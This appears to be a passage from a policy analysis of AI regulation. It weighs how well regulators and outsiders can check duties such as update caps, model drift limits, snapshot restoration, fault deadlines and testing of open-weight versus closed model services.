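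Outsiders can easily count releases, so a cap on update frequency is the easiest update cap to check, but it is also one of the least useful. The drift limit in Illustration 4 is closer to what matters, but checking it requires the tested snapshot and the output probabilities of both that snapshot and the updated version.

A rehearsal shows quite directly whether the company can restore a snapshot. It is harder to prove when the company had reason to believe a fault was serious. Internal messages may show the date, which would let an inspector find the breach, but an unspoken suspicion leaves no record. The deadline is clearer if the duty also starts when a test fails or the regulator gives an order, as in Illustration 5.

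The deployment duty varies most in how well its parts can be checked. Outside reviewers can count security flaws in code without knowing which version of the system wrote it, and an inspector can confirm that the operator carried out its 500 daily reviews. But if a few employees know about a rare danger and keep it out of the records, the regulator will probably find out only if one of them comes forward. Duties on the company as a whole have the same weakness, because a regulator can't tell from a missing report whether the company found nothing or hid what it found.

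Anyone can fingerprint a downloadable model's released file, test it at length and read its log probabilities, so outsiders can check much of what the developer says about the original version. They can also use the file as a trustworthy reference for testing other companies' services, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin did when they compared 31 of them with Meta's own weights. For a closed model, outsiders usually have to use earlier answers from the same company's service as the reference.

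Once someone runs a private copy that keeps learning, the developer may know no more about it than the regulator does. A bank or hospital that hosts its own copy can keep snapshots and logs, and an inspector can examine them there. For copies on thousands of home computers, a regulator can realistically check only what the developer did before publishing the weights.
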